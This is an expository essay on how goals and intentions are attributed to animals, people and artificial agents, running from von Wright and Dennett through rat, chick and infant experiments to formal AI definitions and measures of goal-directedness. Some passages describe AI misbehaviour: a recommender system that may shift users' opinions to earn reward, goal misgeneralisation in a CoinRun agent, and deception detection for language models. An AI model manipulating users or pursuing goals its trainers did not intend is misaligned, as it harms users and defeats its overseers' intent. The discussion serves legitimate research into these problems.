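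Von Wright developed the idea in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971) into a version of the logical connection argument. Schumann, in *Von Wright's theory of action and the "Logical Connection Argument"*, traces the argument to A. I. Melden, who held that we can't identify or describe an intention independently of the action intended. We can describe a cause independently of its effect, as when we describe a spark without mentioning the fire. Melden therefore concluded that intentions don't cause actions.

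Von Wright based his own version on how we check claims about intentions. According to *Explanation and Understanding Revisited*, he argued that we can verify the conclusion of a practical syllogism only by verifying its premises, and vice versa. To establish that the man was running to meet the train, and not to get away from a dog, we have to find out what he wanted and thought, which requires looking at what he does, including what he says.

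Critics have questioned whether this keeps causes out. Rex Martin, in *G. H. von Wright on Explanation and Understanding* (1990), argues that von Wright's schema is itself a lawlike causal principle. Maranhão, in *Von Wright and the Practical Syllogism as a Method of Action Comprehension* (2013), defends the syllogism's validity, but only as a statement of the conditions for understanding an action. On this reading, the man's aim and belief make sense of his running but don't prove that he would run. Maranhão considers this similar to abductive reasoning, in which we infer the best explanation for what we have seen.

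This is a fair description of what someone judging a goal has to do, but a single action usually has several good explanations. If the man strolls on, we can still say he wants to meet the train, as long as we add that he has misread his watch. Bennett (1991) says in *How to read minds in behavior* that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. His earlier paper, *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), concludes that we can't interpret one-off episodes and have to study classes of situations. For example, the man will run when he hears the station clock strike if he has misread his watch, but not if he has given up on meeting the train.

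Von Wright also thought it plausible that only creatures with a language can have the insight into means that his syllogism requires. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, disagrees. She thinks an animal can occupy "islands of practical rationality", where it has reasons for what it does in one kind of situation but can't use them in any other. She says these are the animal's own reasons only if it can make mistakes and its reasons cohere to some extent, both of which we can look for in a creature that doesn't speak.

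### Dennett's thermostat

Dennett's intentional stance is a method of prediction. We assume that something is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and wants. If this works reliably in many different cases, Dennett sees no further question about whether the goals are real.

The obvious worry is that this is too easy. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and thinks it already is. Dennett, who raised this example himself, answers that we gain nothing from this supposition because we already knew the lectern wouldn't move. We gain a great deal with a chess computer, because someone who knows nothing about its circuits can predict that it will move its queen out of danger.

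The thermostat falls somewhere in between, and Dennett is willing to say that it has a belief or two of the simplest kind. He imagines adding to it, perhaps with an eye that detects shivering people or a way of ordering more fuel. With each addition, fewer descriptions of what it is doing will fit. The switch in a bare thermostat could just as well control the heater in a fish tank, but a device that responds to shivering people and buys fuel for the boiler is hard to describe as anything except a device for keeping people warm.

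Many psychologists wanted something more definite. Heyes (1987), in *Contrasting Approaches to the Legitimation of Intentional Language within Comparative Psychology*, examined Dennett's case for describing animals in such language. Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, reports her complaint that Dennett suggested too few experiments, but thinks it may be too harsh because he did propose some. Allen thinks scientists could learn what it is for a mental state to be about something by comparing people, animals and computers, without first defining it. Early chemists learned what gold was in a similar way, by sorting it from other metals by colour, hardness and density and comparing samples.

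Allen also describes Dennett's view that what our mental states are about derives from our bodies' role as survival machines for our genes. On this view, people are in a similar position to a thermostat, whose goal might be said to belong to the engineer who designed it. Whether or not Dennett is right, where a goal came from doesn't determine whose it is now. A girl may start the violin because her parents make her, and ten years later practise because she wants to play well.

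Von Wright would deny that a thermostat has any goal, and Dennett would grant it a very modest one. But both should want to know what happens when the situation changes, because von Wright holds that only further conduct can show which premises were true, and Dennett holds that attributing a goal must let us predict behavior reliably. If an electrician changes the thermostat's setup, we can no longer predict its behavior well by assuming that it is trying to keep the room at 20°C.

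### Rats and disgusting food

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson turned this into an experimental procedure in 1990. They restated their position in reply to two critics in Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away*. We should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires, they argue, only if experiments show that the action results from a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action brings it about. This gives two criteria:

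- the desire criterion: if we change how much the animal wants the outcome, the action should change to match;
- the belief criterion: if we change whether the action produces the outcome, the action should change to match.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, had already tested rats in a way that meets the desire criterion. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on the lever. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Experimenters usually create such an aversion by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. When the rats were put back with the lever, which now produced no food, those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed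 less than the others. This happened both when the two foods had come on separate days and, in another experiment, when they had alternated within each session.

According to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, a reward strengthens an animal's tendency to repeat whatever it has just done in that situation. Every rat had received rewards for pressing, and because the final test included no food, no rat had ever pressed the lever and got something disgusting. If the rats pressed only because of this tendency, the two groups should have pressed equally often. The difference makes sense if the rats had learned that pressing produced this food, had separately learned that the food was disgusting, and combined the two.

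The control group rules out the simpler explanation that illness just made the rats sluggish or wary, since that should have affected both groups. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

A rat that fails such a test may still have the goal, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson report that making a hungry rat thirsty, which ought to change how much it wants a sugar solution, changes its behaviour only if it has already had the solution and dry food pellets while thirsty. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found that making hungry rats less hungry had no detectable effect on how much they pressed, unless the rats had previously eaten the pellets when they weren't deprived of food. Rats seem to have to learn that pellets are less appealing on a full stomach.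 An observer who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the rats weren't pressing for pellets.

Heyes and Dickinson accept that such errors are likely, but they think we can't excuse every failure by saying that the experimenter must have changed the wrong thing. If we did, we would end up attributing beliefs to sunflowers.

### Chicks and receding food

The belief criterion calls for a change in the means-end premise, and Hershberger (1986) made a drastic one in *An approach through the looking-glass*. He put 40 hungry chicks, each a few days old, one at a time in a narrow alley with a familiar food cup. A machine tracked each chick and moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did.

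Suppose the cup is 40 cm in front of one of these chicks. If the chick walks 10 cm towards it, the cup moves 20 cm away, and the gap grows to 50 cm. If the chick instead walks 40 cm away from the cup, the cup follows it for 80 cm and catches up. So the chick can eat only by walking away from its food.

For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did. This was also strange, but they could still reach the cup by walking towards it, though they had to walk further. In half of each group, only the cup moved, and in the other half, everything the chick could see moved with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup. The table shows how often the chicks succeeded.

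| What moved | Twice as far as the chick | Half as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup | 35% | 99% |
| Everything in view | 22% | 94% |

Most of the chicks in the reversed alley kept chasing the cup, which made it move away. When Hershberger turned the machine off, every group succeeded on at least 96% of trials, so the chicks were able to walk to a cup and wanted to.

One chick did much better than the rest of its group. It stretched up its neck, faced the side wall and shuffled sideways until it was opposite a piece of glitter tape above the cup, then put its head down and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. But if it put its head down too soon and saw the cup, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did.

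Hershberger thought the chicks did have an intention, which was to see the cup get bigger, and that their legs moved automatically to reduce the difference between what they saw and what they intended to see. A thermostat works the same way, and reversing the effect of a chick's steps had the same result as connecting a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. If Hershberger is right, a chick has something like an end but no means-end premise, at least when it is walking towards something it can see.

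Allen and Marc Bekoff, the critics to whom Heyes and Dickinson were replying, thought the chicks might have had a belief about means after all, because a chick that gets food on about 30% of its attempts has some reason to think that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson answer with a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small light because food followed it. When the procedure was changed so that pecking cancelled the food, the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. The light was then followed by food again, so the pigeon started pecking again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had been pecking to get food, getting food by not pecking should have taught it to leave the light alone, but the food made it start pecking again.

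This is a good answer for the pigeon, and it may also apply to the chicks for which only the cup moved. Each of those chicks first got better at reaching the food and then got worse, because as it improved it began to turn towards the cup too early, which drove the cup away.

Yet people can fail the same kind of test. Someone riding a bicycle with reversed steering, so that turning the handlebars left makes it go right, will probably fall off, even if he knows how the steering works. He still wants to cross the car park and has true beliefs about how to do it, but he steers by habit before those beliefs can guide him. After two falls, though, he will get off and push. So when a movement doesn't adapt to a changed premise, we should ask whether the agent has any other way of pursuing the end, and whether it turns to one.

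### When a goal becomes a habit

An action can depend on an end at one time and stop depending on it later. In 1982, Adams reported that rats which had earned 100 food rewards by pressing a lever pressed less when he devalued the food, but rats which had earned 500 kept pressing. Thrailkill and Bouton (2014), in *Contextual control of instrumental actions and habits*, describe the usual view of such results, which is that pressing depends on the value of its goal after a little training but can become a habit that doesn't after much more.

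During training, a rat that presses out of habit looks the same as one that presses to get food, and may press even more eagerly. The difference shows only when the food is changed. Similarly, until he arrives, a man who sets off for his old office out of habit on the first morning of a new job looks like someone with a reason to go there.

More training doesn't always produce a habit, though. Rescorla and Colwill reported that it didn't in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training* (1985). In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (2021), Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues trained rats that earned food after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster brought more food. The rats' goal-directed control of their pressing appeared to grow with further training. Perhaps these rats kept noticing that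 food depended on what they did, whereas a rat that gets food at much the same rate however fast it presses may lose track of the connection. Whatever the explanation, an observer can't infer from long practice alone that an agent has stopped pursuing an end.

An action that doesn't come from a belief and a desire need not be a blind habit. Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, sets out the standard distinction between responses, which we explain by associations, and purposive actions, which we explain by the agent's reasons, then argues that there are at least two kinds of purposive action. Changing one premise is useful in either case, because it can show which changes an action responds to before we decide what to call it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, apply this method to a dog that whines at the door when it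 only wants to play in the garden. They ask what the dog would do if its owner were clearly sceptical, and recommend similar comparisons for language models.

### What infants expect

People seem to begin making such judgments before they can talk. In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and two colleagues showed twelve-month-old infants a cartoon in which a small circle approached a large one by jumping over a block that stood between them. The researchers repeated the cartoon until the infants lost interest, then showed them two new films without the block. In one, the small circle made the same jump, and in the other it went straight across.

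The infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had already seen it many times. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. A second group of infants had first seen the same jump with the block off to one side, where it wasn't in the circle's way. These infants didn't look longer at either film, so the first group wasn't simply reacting to the way the circle moved.

Gergely and Csibra explain this by saying that infants expect an agent to take the most efficient path to its goal that the situation allows. The infants connect the goal, the obstacle and the movement as an observer would in writing out a practical syllogism, and from any two of these they can form an expectation about the third. Gergely and Csibra don't think this requires the infants to attribute beliefs or desires to the circle.

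The experiment is evidence about observers, since nobody thinks a circle in a cartoon wants to reach another circle. It suggests that we apply a principle of efficiency very freely and from very early in life, which helps us understand people but misleads us about cartoons.

### Working back from action to goal

In 2009, the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum described such judgments mathematically and called the process inverse planning. A planner works from a goal to actions, and an observer works in the opposite direction, using Bayes' rule:

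P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The probability that an agent has a certain goal, given what it did, is proportional to how likely an agent with that goal would be to do that, multiplied by how likely the goal was to begin with.

Suppose a mouse runs along a corridor that always has food at the east end. It may be trying to reach the food or the east end itself, perhaps because that end is darker. An observer gives each goal a probability of 0.5. She also thinks that on any run the mouse will go the right way for its goal with probability 0.9.

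The mouse goes east. This had a probability of 0.9 under either hypothesis, so each goal gets 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Scaling these numbers to add up to 1 returns each goal to 0.5. Each would still be at 0.5 after a thousand runs east.

Then she moves the food to the west end and lets the mouse see it there, and the mouse goes west. The probability that it would go west was 0.9 if it wants food and 0.1 if it wants to be at the east end.

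| Goal | Before | Probability of going west | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| East end | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

One run in the changed corridor has told her more than a thousand in the old one. (Researchers who train artificial agents face the same ambiguity, under the name goal misgeneralisation.)

The calculation depends on what the mouse knows. Suppose instead that she moves the food while the mouse is away, there is only a 0.5 chance that it has noticed, and it goes east. If it wants food, the probability that it goes east is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5, because a hungry mouse that hasn't noticed will go to the old place. If it wants the east end, the probability is 0.9. The probability that it wants food therefore falls only from 0.5 to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.45), or about 0.36. If she had been sure that the mouse saw the food move, the same run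 would have lowered the probability to 0.1.

### Goals and faults in planning

The figure of 0.9 also relies on the assumption that the mouse is fairly good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without any such assumption. They split an agent into a reward function *R*, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The observer has to find a pair for which *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the policy the agent follows.

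But any reward function can be part of such a pair. Suppose we know that the mouse goes wherever the food is. Here are four explanations.

| What the mouse wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| to reach the food | it does what best achieves what it wants |
| to avoid the food | it does what worst achieves what it wants |
| nothing | it goes to the food whatever it wants |
| to make exactly the movements it makes | at each moment it makes the movement that scores most |

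All four explanations predict the same behaviour, so moving the food again won't tell us which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and even then the explanations fit equally well.

They show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The second explanation is the first with a minus sign on the goal and another on the planning, so it is hardly longer. The last two are at least as hard to rule out, because neither can be much longer than the shortest explanation possible. A few lines added to the shortest program for any pair that fits will compute what the mouse does in each situation, and a few more will turn this into "it wants nothing and does this" or "it gets a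 point for each thing it does", which is the reward function Shah used for the twitching robot.

These proofs assume a programming language in which such simple steps are short, because anyone could invent a language that abbreviates the explanation they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a real person is more complicated than the silly ones. For example, people offer more for goods after thinking of a high number unrelated to the price. A full account of someone's goals and faults would have to say how strong this effect is in each case, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

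The result explains why inverse planning worked for the mouse. The probability of a policy given a goal is an average over all the possible planners, weighted by how probable each one is. Suppose the observer thought the mouse was equally likely to be competent, going the right way with probability 0.9, or perverse, going the wrong way with probability 0.9. Then a mouse that wanted the food would go to it with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and so would a mouse that wanted to avoid it. The observer could not have learned from its run west which it wanted.

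Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what others want, so they must share some of these assumptions. The infants' principle of efficiency is a good candidate. If von Wright's account is right, it supplies another, because it implies that a creature that always did the worst thing for a supposed end wouldn't have that end. What we mean by a goal would then rule out the perverse mouse without an experiment.

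But this settles only extreme cases. Suppose a man says every day that he wants to be asleep by eleven, but he is still looking at his phone at one. He may want to sleep and be bad at stopping, or he may prefer the phone. Many methods for inferring goals assume that people make random mistakes. If so, a month of late nights is overwhelming evidence that he prefers the phone, because random mistakes wouldn't all go the same way. An observer who allows for a systematic fault, such as giving too much weight to the next five minutes, may conclude that he wants to sleep. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that failing to achieve an achievable goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail.

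If the man starts leaving his phone in the kitchen at ten, most of us would take this as good evidence that he wants to sleep. I think we would be right, but we would be assuming that what he does at ten, when the temptation is distant, is a better guide to his goals than what he does at one, and his behaviour alone can't establish that.

Sometimes it helps to look inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only a pair of tens in his hand would beat her, and he would have that about once in 990 hands if his cards were random. But he has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want money and be judging his hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging it by his confidence.

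Alice's call fits both explanations, but if she were a computer program, we could read the code to see which is right. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was more than half. The other would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was less than half. Reading the code settles the matter only if the parts of the program do what their names suggest. To check that the number labelled as an estimate from the cards depends on the cards, we could deal her a worse hand and see whether the number falls.

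## Formal tests for artificial agents

Dealing Alice a worse hand is a small experiment in which we change one thing and see what else changes. Computer scientists have tried to specify which changes would show that an artificial agent has a goal, and how to measure the result.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

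Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Kenton and colleagues draw this as a causal diagram:

choice → position → cheese

The ice determines how the first arrow works, and the location of the cheese determines how the second works. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. We can change either arrow and work out what a mouse that wants cheese should do.

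| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The end is the same in every row, but the means-end premise, "choosing right will probably get the cheese", is true only in the first and last rows. A mouse passes if it learns about each change, perhaps over many trials, and switches sides when the premise becomes false. This is an exact version of Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion. A mouse that chose the right-hand side in every row would fail, even though it would get the cheese as often as a passing mouse in the original situation.

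The method can also distinguish an end from a means. Suppose the experimenters deliver cheese at random, wherever the mouse is. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, being on the right was only a means to cheese. If it still adapts to those changes to end up on the right, it wants to be there for some other reason.

By this definition, the thermostat that an electrician connected to an air conditioner isn't an agent, since it didn't adapt. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They take a similar view of reinforcement learning, in which a program receives numerical rewards and gradually changes to get more of them. Training would have produced a different program if actions had had different effects, but the finished program usually no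 longer changes.

A frozen policy can still cover many situations. A trained robot that can see ice and has learned to allow for it will choose differently on icy days without any change in its policy. This is just as good as a change of policy for judging goals, because what the robot does still depends on what its actions would achieve.

Kenton and colleagues also use their method to find means that designers have overlooked. Some researchers worried that a recommender system might push people towards extreme opinions, because this makes their clicks easier to predict. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original tastes, rather than for actual clicks. But engineers usually build such models from records of past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the records would be different, and so would the model and the policy the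 system learned from it. The system may therefore still be influencing opinions in order to get its reward.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention by supposing that an outcome would happen even if the agent acted differently. On their first, approximate definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

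In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the insurance pays £20,000 and the garage was worth £5,000, Bob gains £15,000 by burning it and nothing by leaving it alone.

- If he were guaranteed the payment without a fire, leaving the garage alone would be worth £20,000 to him. This is at least as good as burning it, so he intended to get the payment.
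- If Alice's car were certain to be destroyed without a fire, leaving the garage alone would still be worth nothing to him. He would still prefer to burn it, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

This solves the problem of the man who removed a stain from his shirt and flooded the kitchen. He would have no reason to wash the shirt if it were certain to become clean anyway, but he would still have a reason to wash it if the kitchen were certain to flood anyway.

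The first definition fails when someone acts for several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax. Suppose these benefits are worth 4, 3 and 3 to her and the donation costs her 5, so giving is worth 4 + 3 + 3 − 5 = 5. If she kept her money, a guarantee of any one benefit would give her at most 4, which is less than 5, but a guarantee of any two would give her at least 6. Ward and colleagues therefore allow an outcome to be intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make the alternative at least as good as the action, provided that no smaller part of the set would do so. Each of the three benefits belongs to such a set. The charity's newsletter, which she receives but doesn't care about, belongs to none, because any set that included it would work just as well without it.

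The last refinement to the definition concerns luck. A recommendation program gets a reward whenever a user keeps watching, and some users fall asleep with the app running. The program intends people to keep watching when its choice of video makes the difference, but not when they are asleep. So the definition must specify the circumstances in which the agent intends an outcome, again without including any unnecessary ones.

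In the full definition, π is the policy the agent follows and π′ is another policy it could have followed. The agent intends the outcomes Y in the circumstances W if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed in W as it would be under π],

and no smaller Y or W would satisfy this. E[U | π] is the expected utility of following π, calculated from the agent's own beliefs. A man driving to his uncle's house to kill him might run over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because he didn't know who it was.

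Observers often don't know an artificial agent's beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a version based on behaviour, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent makes the best choice after every possible change and switches policies only when it gains by doing so. They admit that their account assumes a system that uses a causal model of its environment in this robustly optimal way, and that it is unclear how far language models, for example, do this.

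Real agents fall short of this, so the behavioural version can give wrong results. Suppose a woman waters her plants to make them grow, and one day absent-mindedly waters them in the rain. The behavioural version would wrongly imply that this was never her aim. A robot that jammed whenever we altered its surroundings would cause the opposite mistake, because any change in its behaviour could look like evidence of an intention.

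### Scoring a policy

Instead of a yes or no, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score. It measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by supposing that it acts at random. When the agent makes one decision, the score is

MEG = max over β of E[log p_β(action)] − log(1/n),

where n is the number of available actions and E is an average over what the agent really does. (MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.) The probabilities p_β come from a model of an agent that pursues the goal with a degree of reliability β:

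p_β(a) = e^{βU(a)} / the sum of e^{βU(b)} over all available actions b.

This is the most random policy that achieves a given level of success, so the model includes as few assumptions as possible about the agent beyond its goal and skill.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese equally often on its left and right, and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The calculation below uses natural logarithms.

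1. Let getting the cheese have utility 1 and missing it −1. The model then goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^{−β}).
2. Find the β that best predicts the mouse. The model's probability is 0.8 when e^{2β} = 4, so β = log 2, or about 0.69.
3. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
4. For a model that tosses a coin, the average is log 0.5 ≈ −0.69.
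5. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score with two actions. In bits, the unit used for the walker, the two scores are about 0.28 and 1.

A score of zero means that supposing the mouse is after cheese doesn't help us predict what it does. The mouse may be moving at random, or its moves may not affect whether it gets cheese. But a mouse that always turns right also scores zero, because it goes towards the cheese exactly half the time. Its score for the goal of reaching the right-hand side would be 0.69. A zero is therefore evidence only against the particular goal being tested.

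A high score isn't always evidence for the goal either. A mouse that always ran away from cheese would score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give such scores a minus sign. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the mouse isn't pursuing cheese with perfectly perverse planning, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't rule that out.

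When we don't know the goal, we can calculate the score for many utility functions and take the highest. If these include functions of the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as we would expect from Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider only functions of other things, such as where the agent ends up.

Both kinds of score were tested on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal area without being blown off a cliff. As the goal area grew from one square to as many as four, the score of the best policy for the true goal fell, because more policies would now have succeeded and success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those. An observer could similarly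 conclude that a man who always buys bread at the nearest bakery wouldn't eat any other bread.

### The coin at the end of the level

The score depends on how an agent behaves in the situations it usually meets, and two goals may be impossible to tell apart in those situations, as food and the east end were in the mouse's corridor. Ward and colleagues discuss a well-known case. In 2022, Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues studied an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard game, the player starts at the left end of each level and the coin is always at the right end.

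When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept going to the end of the level, though it could still run and jump well. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal its trainers didn't want. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) concludes more generally that a reward function may represent a goal that the agent trained on it doesn't adopt.

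The agent carried on to the end both when the researchers moved the coin out of sight and when they put it directly in front of the agent. Wanting the coin but wrongly believing that coins are always at the end would explain the first result well, but not the second. Guaranteeing the coin made no difference, so by the behavioural version of the definition of intention, the agent didn't intend to get it. Ward and colleagues add that the coin might still have been one of several reasons. Checking every combination of outcomes wasn't practical, so the experiment shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself.

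Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, collected them wherever they were. When the coin was right in front of it, the agent no longer travelled to the end of the level. By the same definition, it did intend to get the coin.

### Must a capable agent know its means?

An agent that can achieve many different goals presumably has some information about what its actions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. They use "world model" to mean a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. The term has many other meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, and some people use it for programs that generate video.

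The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two available actions. The agent can see which state it is in, every state can be reached from every other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent is a fixed, deterministic rule that chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far. A goal may be a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as picking up a key and then opening a door, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

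If *n* is greater than 1, then for each probability P that an action leads to a certain state, we can extract an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof uses goals that offer the agent a choice. Suppose a robot has to push a stiff door ten times. Before it starts, it must bet on whether the door will open at most *k* times or more than *k* times, and it succeeds if the bet is right. If it bets on "more than *k*" when *k* is 6 and on "at most *k*" when *k* is 7, we can infer that the door opens on about seven pushes in ten, because the robot's choices depend on that rate even if it never reports it.

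The table shows the largest possible error when P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1.

| Longest goal the agent can handle (*n*) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 11 steps | 0.24 |
| 101 steps | 0.07 |
| 1,001 steps | 0.02 |

The bound is less useful for rare events. If P is 0.01 and *n* is 101, the error could be about 0.015, which is larger than P. An agent could therefore handle goals of a hundred steps without knowing about something that happens one time in a hundred.

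Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate probabilities, and the average error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and relaxes the assumption that the agent sees everything.

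*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) starts from changes in the environment rather than a range of goals. In one of its simulations, a doctor adapts her treatment when the pattern of disease in a population changes. An observer can work out from how she adapts which conditions cause which, even without seeing the conditions directly.

These results support the view that an agent can't pursue many ends well without information about means. They also partly get around Bennett's problem, that we can't learn what an animal wants without knowing what it thinks, or vice versa. Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the agent its goals and then inferring the model, which an observer who has to discover the goals can't do.

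The theorem concerns agents that are competent at a wide range of goals, so it doesn't show that every agent with a goal must have such a model. A chick that wants only to eat, for example, may not be competent at a wide range of goals. Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about agents whose goals must be achieved by their next action. Such an agent can choose perfectly, but an observer may learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices. A practical syllogism also has little to explain in these cases.

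The theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, as Richens and colleagues say explicitly. It does not show that the agent uses the model to decide what to do. An observer may be able to tell how stiff a door is from how a man pushes it, but this doesn't mean that the man reasons from its stiffness. To tell whether the agent uses the model, we would need to know whether changing only the information inside the agent would change its choice.

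The original theorem can't settle the dispute about recognition either, because its agent sees the complete state of the environment and can always tell whether it has achieved its goal. The government that wants to reduce a pollutant to an undetectable level can't always tell whether it has succeeded.

### Looking inside the network

Some researchers have looked for plans and goals inside trained neural networks. Richens and colleagues cite work by Thomas Bush and others (2025) as a sign that agents trained without an explicit model may learn to plan. Bush's group studied an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They could predict from the network's internal activity which way the agent would later push the boxes, and they could change its route by changing that activity. This is better evidence that a means-end premise guides the agent's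 behavior than a model that only an observer extracts, because changing the agent's internal activity changed its behavior to match.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that researchers can find a network's goals by examining its weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal.

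The experiment is too limited to support this conclusion. The networks sorted points into two groups and had no goal to pursue over several steps, and Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the failure may be due to the program that read the weights. That program also received only the weights, whereas Bush's group looked at activity while the agent was playing. A goal might depend on the weights even if it can't be read from them alone.

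Rajcic and Søgaard cite a 2024 experiment by Mohamady El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that cells in the brains of mice track how far the mouse has progressed through a task. They take this to show that the mice needn't represent a particular goal to reach it. If so, a researcher who looked inside an agent for a representation of its goal might find none, even though the agent was pursuing that goal. But an agent that tracks its progress still has to treat some states as further along than others, and an experimenter could change which states those are.

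Another test gives an agent two goals at once. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes a rat that sometimes wants a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, and at other times wants the yellow cheese and a small pink one. If it wanted all three, the best route might not be any mixture of its two usual routes. So an agent that has practised each goal separately and then finds an efficient new route for both is probably reasoning from its goals, while one that switches between its old routes may only have two habits.

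### How much depends on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, such a measure shows only how well an observer's model fits the system. Some of their examples concern goals that an agent can do nothing to achieve. If there is no cheese in the maze, no way of moving is more likely to get it than any other, so a mouse that wanders at random can't be distinguished from one that wants cheese. The same is true if the mouse is about to fall into a black hole whatever it does.

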